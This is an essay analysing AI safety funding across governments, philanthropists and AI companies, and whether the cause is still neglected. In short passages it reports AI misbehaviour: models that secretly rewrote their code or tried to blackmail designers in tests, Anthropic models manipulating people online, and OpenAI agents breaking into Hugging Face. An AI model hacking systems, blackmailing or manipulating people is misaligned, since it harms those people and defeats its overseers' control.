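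Other governments spend smaller amounts. Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years, or about US$7 million a year. Australia announced roughly $20 million for its own. The $9.8 million often cited for the European Union's AI Office appears to cover outside technical help in assessing AI models, not the salaries of the office's own staff, who enforce the EU's AI Act. Enforcement may reduce the danger as much as research does.

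### Did governments overtake philanthropy?

Announced government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023. Britain's £100 million was worth about $125 million at the time, and NSF awarded another $11 million for safety research that year, compared with roughly $80 million from private donors.

Governments probably did not outspend philanthropists in 2023, because Britain did not spend the whole £100 million that year. If it had spread the money evenly over two years, the British and US governments together would have spent about $73 million in 2023, slightly less than philanthropists did. On the same assumption, they would have spent $82 million in 2024, including $10 million each from NSF and NIST, compared with $88 million from philanthropists. Government and philanthropic spending may therefore have been about equal for a year or two, but the difference is too small to say which was higher.

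By 2025 private donors were giving far more than governments, with a total of $566 million that year. The British and American institutes had about $99 million between them, and adding Canada's institute and a year's share of Safeguarded AI would bring the government total to around $125 million. Counting ARIA's whole budget for that year as safety spending would be a gross overestimate, and would still put the government total below $400 million.

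This comparison leaves out all of China's spending and a good deal of public money elsewhere. NSF and the US defence research agency, for example, run a joint programme called AI Forge, which offers universities about $1.5 million each for work on interpretability, control and robustness. Governments also pay professors who study related subjects without a safety grant. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate that universities contribute about as much to AI safety as effective altruist funders do, even after heavily discounting research that is only loosely relevant. How much to discount is a matter of judgement, so the estimate could easily be several times too high or too low.

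### What companies disclose

AI companies probably employ more of the leading safety researchers than any foundation supports, but none of them publishes a safety budget. The closest thing to one is a disclosure from Anthropic in September 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how the company divides its computing power, how much of its research AI carries out, and how well people oversee its AI agents. The company estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its research and development computing between 13 and 20 July, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports. AI-driven research and development used about 12 percent.

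This figure is useful, but it covers one week at one company, and the company decided what counted as safety. It also leaves out salaries, which may be a large part of the cost of work such as interpretability. Converting it to dollars would require knowing how much Anthropic spends on research computing. Each $1 billion a year of that spending would mean $60 million for safety. Anthropic says it plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data to monitor such figures, which would make later figures more credible.

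Promises of computing power can be as unreliable as promises of money. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would give a new "Superalignment" team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, but it disbanded the team ten months later. The team's grant programme did pay outside researchers about $9.9 million in 2024.

The companies say little about their safety spending, so outsiders have had to guess. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates the annual cost of safety work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a smaller company, Conjecture, by multiplying the number of safety researchers by their average pay, then doubling the result to cover other costs. The total for the four companies is $32 million, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

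Doubling wages to estimate total spending is the weakest step. It is based on the tax returns of two nonprofits, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose total expenses were 1.6 times its wages, and Redwood Research, where the ratio was 3.3. Redwood's ratio would raise the estimate from $32 million to about $53 million. But neither nonprofit trains the largest models, and experiments on those models need a lot of expensive computing. The survey describes its own figure as probably too low. At Anthropic's rate of 6 percent, a company with a research computing budget of $533 million a year would spend $32 million of it on safety, not counting researchers' wages.

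*Safety Spending at Scale*, a web page, gives a much higher guess of $400 million to $700 million for the leading companies' internal safety spending in 2025. It cites no source, and it counts reinforcement learning from human feedback, some of which is ordinary product work. Its estimate of philanthropic spending that year, $150 million to $250 million, is less than half of what Manifund found, so there is no good reason to trust the company figure either. This guess and the earlier one use different methods and definitions, so the more than tenfold difference between them doesn't necessarily reflect a rise in company spending.

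Companies' gifts to outside researchers are easier to trace, and the cash amounts are small. The largest AI companies set up a joint AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with just over $10 million. It has announced no grants in 2026 and seems to be winding down. Mercor, which supplies experts to train AI models, announced a $5 million fund in September. The larger gifts are in kind. OpenAI and Anthropic will give Britain's new AI biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice what the government is investing in it. The companies set the price of those credits, and the laboratory may not use them all.

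Investors have also put more than $250 million into start-ups such as Protect AI and Goodfire, which sell AI security or interpretability tools. The table leaves out this money because investors expect a profit and because customers mostly want protection from hackers. Some of the tools may still help prevent a catastrophe.

### What the new rules make companies pay for

Rules will soon require companies to pay for some safety work, mostly documentation, incident reports and audits.

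The broadest commitment in the United States is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six of the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Most of these companies already had safety teams, so the promise to form them may add little. ABC News noted in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies, and President Trump described the arrangement as "self-policing".

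State laws impose binding safety requirements on AI developers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to large developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million. According to the Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), they must publish a safety framework explaining how they will handle serious risks, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California has required frameworks and incident reports since January 2026, but allows 15 days for the reports. Illinois was the first state to require large developers to pay for an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

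None of these measures sets a minimum safety budget or requires any research. The maximum fine for a first violation of the New York law is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company just above the threshold and a much smaller share for the largest companies. The fine alone is unlikely to change how much a company spends on safety, though the bad publicity might.

Audits could still bring in significant money by this field's standards. If the six companies each spent $5 million a year on them (an invented figure), the total would be $30 million, three times the budget of the American government's centre. The money would pay to check whether companies follow their own procedures. An auditor may find that a company cannot tell whether its model is deceiving it, but someone else would have to fund the research to solve that problem.

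### Safety spending beside capital spending

Advocates of more safety funding often compare it with what the industry spends on building AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft made about $410 billion in capital expenditures in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. That year, private donors and the British and American institutes had about $665 million for safety, or 0.16 percent of that amount. Adding the highest guess for the companies' own safety work raises the share to 0.33 percent.

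It is unclear whether the ratio is rising. The four companies plan to spend as much as $740 billion in 2026, based on the figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Safety spending outside the companies will rise to 0.26 percent of that if donors meet their forecasts, but fall to 0.09 percent if they give only the roughly $600 million that outsiders can already trace.

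The ratio compares two different kinds of spending. Capital spending pays for buildings, chips and power equipment that will last for years, and at Amazon some of it pays for warehouses. Much of the computing capacity will run ordinary business software. The $410 billion also leaves out what OpenAI and Anthropic spend on salaries and on renting computers. Safety money pays largely for people. If the industry builds twice as many data centres, inventing a good way to test models for dangerous abilities does not cost twice as much, though running the tests may cost more.

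Nobody knows what the right ratio of safety spending to capital spending would be, and a donor cannot work out from the current ratio how much good another dollar would do. Capital spending may be some guide to how fast the danger is growing, if bigger data centres lead to more powerful models and more powerful models are more dangerous.

The ratio is more useful for judging what companies can afford. One percent of the four companies' capital spending in 2025 would have been $4.1 billion, more than twice what Manifund expects all private donors to give in 2026. So when companies leave safety research to foundations, a shortage of money is unlikely to be the reason. This fits the grantmakers' explanation that no company gets the full benefit of making AI safer, but it would also fit the explanation that companies have considered the danger and think it is small.

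The ratio is also not a reason to favour catastrophic risk over present harms. Humanity AI's $100 million a year is about 0.02 percent of the same capital spending. If a tiny share of the industry's budget is proof of neglect, then research on present harms such as biased loan decisions is neglected too.

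## Whether the argument survives the growth in spending

Under the logarithmic rule, the next dollar does k/r of good, where k combines importance and tractability and r is yearly spending. If r rises a hundredfold, the next dollar does less good than before unless k also rises a hundredfold. Spending on catastrophic AI risk has grown by about that much. Private donors gave roughly $9 million in 2017, the year after Karnofsky called the cause highly neglected, and will probably give between $600 million (the traceable total) and $1.85 billion (the forecast) in 2026.

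### How far k would have to rise

The table shows how many times larger k must be than in 2017 for the next dollar to do as much good as it did then. In the last column, benefit grows with the square root of spending, so returns diminish more slowly.

| Growth in yearly spending | Rise in k, logarithmic returns | Rise in k, square-root returns |
|---|---|---|
| 67-fold ($600 million in 2026) | 67 | 8 |
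| 100-fold | 100 | 10 |
| 206-fold ($1.85 billion in 2026) | 206 | 14 |

A greater danger could offset some of the growth in spending. Suppose a donor in 2017 put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 200, as in the earlier example. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). A donor who moved from 1 in 200 to 1 in 10 would consider catastrophe 20 times as likely. If spending rose a hundredfold and returns are logarithmic, tractability would still have to rise fivefold (100 ÷ 20) to offset the rest.

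Hubinger's figure is a personal guess. Nolan also cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly severe. A donor who accepted 5 percent would need tractability to rise tenfold, and a sceptic who still says 1 in 200 would need it to rise a hundredfold.

In 2017, a 1 percent increase in the field's budget was $90,000, perhaps enough for one researcher. With spending a hundred times higher, a 1 percent increase is $9 million. Tractability has risen fivefold only if that $9 million solves five times as large a share of the problem as the $90,000 did in 2017.

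There is some reason to think a fivefold rise is possible, but nobody has measured it. Researchers in 2017 had to imagine a system that deceived its developers. By 2025, Open Philanthropy could cite models that had secretly rewritten their code or tried to blackmail their designers in artificial tests. It also said that new AI tools had made some safety work easier, such as proving mathematically that software does what it should. But Samuel Marks, who leads another of Anthropic's safety teams, says researchers still have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Hubinger adds that Anthropic is not clearly on track to solve the problem for AI much smarter than people.

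With square-root returns, however, the same donor concludes that the next dollar does twice as much good as in 2017, even if tractability has not changed. A danger 20 times as likely more than offsets the tenfold fall.

The next dollar for AI safety only has to do more good than it would elsewhere, not as much as a dollar did in 2017. If a dollar for AI safety did 100 times as much good as the alternatives in 2017, and does a fifth as much good now as it did then, it is still 20 times as good as the alternatives. This is a reasonable defence of the grants, but it depends on how large the original advantage was, which the funders never calculated.

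The growth since 2024 is harder to explain by greater danger. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the organization committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. If spending across the field has also grown sixfold, someone who put the danger at 5 percent in 2024 would have to put it at 30 percent now for the argument to be as strong, unless tractability has risen.

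Coefficient instead says that it was slow to fund technical work in 2024 and has been catching up. If so, it was leaving very good projects unfunded. As it funds them, each additional dollar should do less good, which would be a sign that it had corrected a mistake.

Manifund points out that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders have been in the field for years. AI's fame has not yet brought in much money from new donors. Most foundations still stay away from the subject, and in that sense it remains neglected. But r is measured in dollars, and a billion from a longtime donor uses up the best opportunities as quickly as a billion from a new one.

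### Small for its stakes

Spending on AI safety is no longer small in absolute terms, so funders now more often say that it is small relative to the size of the problem. Open Philanthropy wrote in October 2025 that the field was "underfunded relative to the scale of the risks". As evidence, it cited climate change, which received $9 billion to $15 billion from philanthropists in 2023, about 20 times what AI safety received in 2024.

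Dividing those sums by 20 puts AI safety funding at $450 million to $750 million in 2024. The field survey described earlier found about $88 million from private donors that year, which would make climate giving at least 100 times as large. Open Philanthropy presumably used a broader definition of AI safety, although a narrower one would have made the cause look five times more neglected.

ClimateWorks has newer figures for climate. Its *Funding trends 2026* estimates that foundations and individuals gave between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion to limit climate change in 2024. Its *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* gives $6 billion for the same year, presumably because it covers foundations alone. Dividing these by the 2026 figures for AI safety gives the following ratios.

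| Climate giving in 2024 | AI safety at $1.85 billion | AI safety at $600 million |
|---|---|---|
| $11.7–18.4 billion | 6 to 10 times | 20 to 31 times |
| $6 billion | 3 times | 10 times |

The ratio of 20 is out of date if donors meet their forecasts, but it may still be about right if they give only what outsiders can trace.

Either way, showing that AI safety is underfunded requires a ratio of k as well as a ratio of spending. A donor who assigns the two causes the same k should want them to receive equal sums, so AI safety would need at least six times its 2026 forecast to match the broader climate figure. A donor who thinks climate work has ten times the k, perhaps because its remedies are better understood, should want AI safety spending to stop growing at about the present forecast.

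At the other extreme, suppose AI safety has 20 times the k of climate. ClimateWorks estimates that climate receives about 2.1 percent of all philanthropy worldwide, so under the rule AI safety would receive 20 × 2.1 = 42 percent. Few funders would defend that, and the field could not spend it well. The logarithmic model is presumably unreliable at spending levels so far from current ones.

In 2016 Karnofsky claimed that few others were funding AI safety. Even someone who put the danger close to zero had to accept that. The newer claim, that AI safety is underfunded for its stakes, may well be true, but such a person has no reason to accept it.

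### Company money and independent money

Funders also say that safety research inside AI companies cannot replace research that others pay for. The break-even table already accounts for this by leaving out company spending, and independent funding alone has grown by a factor of at least 67. So even if the funders are right, the field is no longer as neglected as it was in 2016, though their argument may show which work donors should fund.

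Several AI company insiders gave evidence on this in the autumn of 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier and was moving to METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety, because falling behind is too damaging.

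Yoshua Bengio went further in October and asked researchers who put safety first to leave the companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he says that safety work there sometimes conflicts with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He was also recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded that aims to build safe AI. He says that it and similar groups lack time and "people like you".

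Bengio concedes that company researchers have far more information and resources than outsiders do. These researchers also publish findings that embarrass their employers. Benton's evidence of danger includes an incident in which Anthropic's models manipulated people online, for which he cites Anthropic's own published assessment. Hubinger and Marks were still working for Anthropic when they endorsed much of what Coxon said, and people who feared for their jobs would be unlikely to tell the public that their employer may help to kill everyone.

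So the resignations are better evidence that companies spend too little on safety than that their research is untrustworthy. Outsiders mainly lack access. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a Redwood researcher and two from METR spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Philanthropy paid for Redwood's expertise, but the investigators got in because OpenAI invited them. If OpenAI had refused, a larger grant would not have helped, but a law requiring inspections would have.

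Independent funding may also come to depend on the AI companies. TNW notes that the next wave of donations is likely to come from shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that the grantees examine. A fall in those shares could cut the budget for outside checks just when the companies are under most pressure to save money. In the base case of *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a model of future giving, Anthropic's founders supply about 54 percent of the target for safety funding. In the most optimistic case, the OpenAI Foundation supplies about 57 percent of the target.

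Some funders avoid industry money. Manifund reports that the Astralis Foundation, for example, takes none from major AI companies or their employees. The Alignment Project offers a compromise. Anthropic and others fund it through Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which has announced the first 60 grants to outside researchers. These researchers are freer than Anthropic employees, though perhaps not as free as those whose funders take no industry money.

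For donors, this favours funding audits, investigations and criticism over research that the companies would do anyway. It also gives donors without AI shares an advantage over those whose wealth depends on them.

### Gaps inside the field

Even if the field has plenty of money, parts of it may have very little. In late 2025 Coefficient's AI governance team listed gaps that included policy work in many countries, tools for detecting dangerous AI behaviour in everyday use, and technology to verify international treaties. The team said that most useful activities had no significant project behind them.

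Advocacy was another neglected area. The Center for AI Policy lobbied the US Congress for strong safety laws for two years and held more than 400 meetings with staffers before it ran out of money. A former employee estimated that advocacy received under 3 percent of AI safety funding, though he conceded that the centre had hired too quickly and that this probably put funders off.

Both of those gaps have since attracted large sums. Astralis, which focuses on Asia and Europe, expected to raise about $100 million in 2026. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that groups seeking stricter AI rules spent $44.4 million in the American midterm elections, while groups allied with the industry spent $27.9 million. Anthropic had given $40 million to the nonprofit behind one of the safety networks. Election advertising does not replace briefings for congressional staff, but a funder can no longer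 call political work on AI safety as a whole neglected.

A funding gap is a good reason to give if the work would be valuable and is held back by a lack of money. Gaps alone prove little, because every field has them. Funders themselves cite climate as a well-funded cause, yet ClimateWorks says climate funding remains heavily concentrated in the United States and Europe while clean energy spreads fast in poorer countries. A climate funder could call those countries neglected, just as AI safety funders point to gaps in their own field. If such gaps are enough, it is hard to think of a field that would not count as neglected.

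The test is more useful if the funder has to explain why the gap exists. Coefficient's team said the main reason was that it and other funders did not receive promising applications. In that case, there was more need for people to start projects than for another donor.

### Money waiting for grantmakers

In a May 2026 appeal for job applicants, Muehlhauser made a similar point about Coefficient itself. He said a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. He wrote that with one fewer grantmaker, the money would usually "just sit in an account for another year".

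Scott Alexander, a writer who sometimes evaluates grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was puzzled because he could name five organisations that he thought could make good use of an extra $10 million, including METR and Apollo, which tests AI models for deception. He added that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people for a month or two to evaluate applicants, then distributes millions of dollars on their advice. He argued that if this works, Coefficient should be able to do it too, and that if it doesn't, the fund may be doing harm and should stop.

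Muehlhauser replied that good organisations can have room for more money for several reasons. Some want a wider range of donors, some have grown since their last grant, and some are waiting for Coefficient to investigate them. Others could do good with more money, but not enough good to meet Coefficient's standard. He expected most of the new staff time on his team to go into planning new organisations and persuading people to found them, which takes much longer than judging applications.

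Alexander's dilemma is slightly oversimplified, because a quick process can find good grants and still miss the best ones. But his question shows that the neglectedness argument depends partly on where a donor gives. If Coefficient has too few staff to grant the money it already has, another $1 million does little good this year. A donor who can vet organisations independently, and gives the $1 million directly to one that is waiting for funding, may do a great deal of good. Muehlhauser's remark about projects that fall short of the standard also shows that returns have diminished, since an early funder in an empty field would rarely have so many acceptable projects to turn down.

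By September Coefficient Giving had moved some way towards Alexander's position. A typical grant now needed approval from only one person besides its investigator, and Coefficient had approved $10 million for an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety 12 days after the first conversation. It still called staff time the main limit and said it was hiring aggressively. Manifund found no open roles on Coefficient's careers page in mid-October, though Coefficient may have just filled them. Faster decisions get money out sooner but leave less time to notice problems like the one that made the OpenAI grant so controversial.

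The shortage also helps explain why Open Philanthropy told outside donors that it could usually recommend grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' next dollar for AI safety. Some conservative groups are a poor fit for Good Ventures, and some grantees don't want a single donor to supply most of their budget. A dollar from someone else could therefore allow Good Ventures to give about a dollar more. This is a good reason for a new donor to give, but it shows only that money from people other than Tuna and Moskovitz is scarce. If Good Ventures would have spent the matching dollar on another safety project, the match adds no money to the field.

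Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that the stock market listings of OpenAI and Anthropic could lead to about $40 billion a year in new giving across all causes. If a tenth of it went to AI safety, the field would get another $4 billion a year, more than twice the 2026 forecast. The Counterfactual, a blog, argues that using such sums to expand existing fellowships and research groups will not be enough to solve AI safety. Coefficient's answer is to build up organisations now so that they can use the money when it arrives. That may be wise, but it prepares for a crowded field, and under Oehlsen's definition, expected future money makes a cause less neglected.

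### If AI agents do the research

Cheap research by AI agents could end the shortage of people. It seems obvious that this would make each donated dollar go further, but under logarithmic returns it does not. Let c be the cost of a unit of research, so that r dollars buy r/c units. Then

benefit = k × ln(r/c) = k × ln(r) − k × ln(c)

The slope with respect to r is still k/r, so the cost of research doesn't affect how much good the next dollar does. If c falls to a tenth, the next dollar buys ten times as much work, but so does every dollar before it, which leaves harder problems for the next one. If returns follow a square root instead, a tenfold fall in cost makes the next dollar √10, or about 3.2, times as valuable.

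Agents might also raise k by solving problems that people could not. In that case, funding for computing power could be very useful, and a single grantmaker could approve a large amount of it quickly. Coefficient Giving already encourages grantees to ask for larger computing budgets.

AI companies own the best models and pay less to run them than a nonprofit would. They could do most of the research on catastrophic risk themselves, if they choose to. Outsiders would then be most useful for checking it, especially when a company has used a model to study whether that same model is safe. Checking may remain slow and expensive, because a convincing but wrong safety result could be worse than none.

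Donors would also have to decide when to spend. If AI agents will be much better researchers in two years, $1 million may buy more research then than now. That is a reason to save some of the money, unless the donor expects the danger to arrive first or thinks people must start now to be able to judge what the agents produce. None of this favors catastrophic risk over present harms, since the same agents could check thousands of loan or benefit decisions for discrimination.

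### Who votes on AI

Berger told Smith that philanthropy suits causes that have a strong ethical case but will not win a majority of voters and have no clear market behind them. Funders have long seen catastrophic AI risk as one of these causes.

Politicians now hear about the danger. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for tools to slow automated AI development. In September, Bengio warned the UN Security Council about uncontrolled AI agents (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). After the midterms, Hashim (2026) predicted in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that in early 2027 Congress would pass tough safety standards and mandatory testing for the most powerful models, though President Trump would still have to sign them.

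It is less clear that voters were thinking about catastrophe. In one poll, 56 percent said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more people cited corruption or the cost of living (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #85*). A Republican pollster found that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 percent (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The two results are compatible if the pollster asked for a single main reason, since AI can matter to many voters without being their main reason.

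The clearest results were on data centres, which voters opposed in 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) cites a May Gallup survey in which seven in ten Americans opposed building one in their own community. These people are worried about a building near their homes. Blocking construction might slow AI down a little, but they would not necessarily support research on whether models deceive their developers.

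Catastrophic risk therefore has many prominent advocates and rich backers, but perhaps still no large group of voters who put it first. Gage found that AI ethics had influence but no election spending, so Gebru's allies can now say that their side is the one without a political machine. Election wins are hard to attribute to the spending, however, because most of the losing candidates were Republicans in a very bad year for their party.

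New laws provide little funding for research, so a donor could accept that politicians no longer neglect catastrophic risk and stop funding campaigns about it, but continue to support Redwood Research.

### When a donor should stop

Funders use neglectedness as a reason to limit their spending in other areas. When asked why Coefficient does not do more for American democracy, Berger told Smith that it was "not as neglected" as other problems. A funder that takes this reasoning seriously should be able to say what would lead it to limit its spending on AI.

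Coefficient could get the most direct evidence by comparing the least promising AI grant it made in a year with the best malaria or farm animal grant it turned down. If the rejected grant looked better, Coefficient should stop expanding its AI budget. Outsiders would learn more from even a rough published version of this comparison than from another estimate of total spending.

A donor should also stop funding work that others would continue. Berger says that Redwood's kind of expertise clearly would not exist without philanthropy, but governments sometimes fund such work. Bengio reports that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work. A donor could test this by announcing a cut to a grant two years ahead and seeing whether anyone else replaces the money. The test would be sensible for a popular training course but risky for the only group able to investigate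 an accident.

Evidence that AI is becoming safer would also give donors a reason to stop funding catastrophic risk research. If agents became more capable and more independent for several years while outside testers found fewer and fewer cases of them breaking rules, a donor should lower their estimate of the probability of catastrophe. The Hugging Face incident is evidence for raising it.

Poor research results should also count, though advocates will find this harder to accept. Suppose spending stays near its 2026 level for three years and outsiders still find no method that works reliably on the newest models. The danger would be as great as ever, but tractability would look low, and k could fall. Many people would react by asking for more money. To guard against that, funders should say beforehand what results they would regard as failure in a research programme. Money withdrawn after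 such a failure might go to other ways of reducing the danger, such as the reporting rules and independent assessments that Benton wants.

If Coefficient cut back even partly, global health would still be more likely to gain than research on present harms. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* describes Coefficient's July 2026 announcement of $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations. TNW reports that Coefficient called the sum a one-off surge, which suggests global health could absorb more in later years.

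A donor who wants to stay within AI must choose between catastrophic risk and present harms. If Humanity AI's $100 million a year were all that present harms received, work on catastrophic risk would need 6 to 18 times the k for the next dollar to do equal good. Present harms receive other money too, so the true threshold is lower. At a hypothetical $300 million a year, it would be 2 to 6 times. A donor who thinks the k of catastrophic risk is 100 times as large should keep funding it under any of these thresholds, but one who thinks it is only one and a half times as large should already be funding research on present harms, such as how automated systems treat borrowers and asylum seekers.
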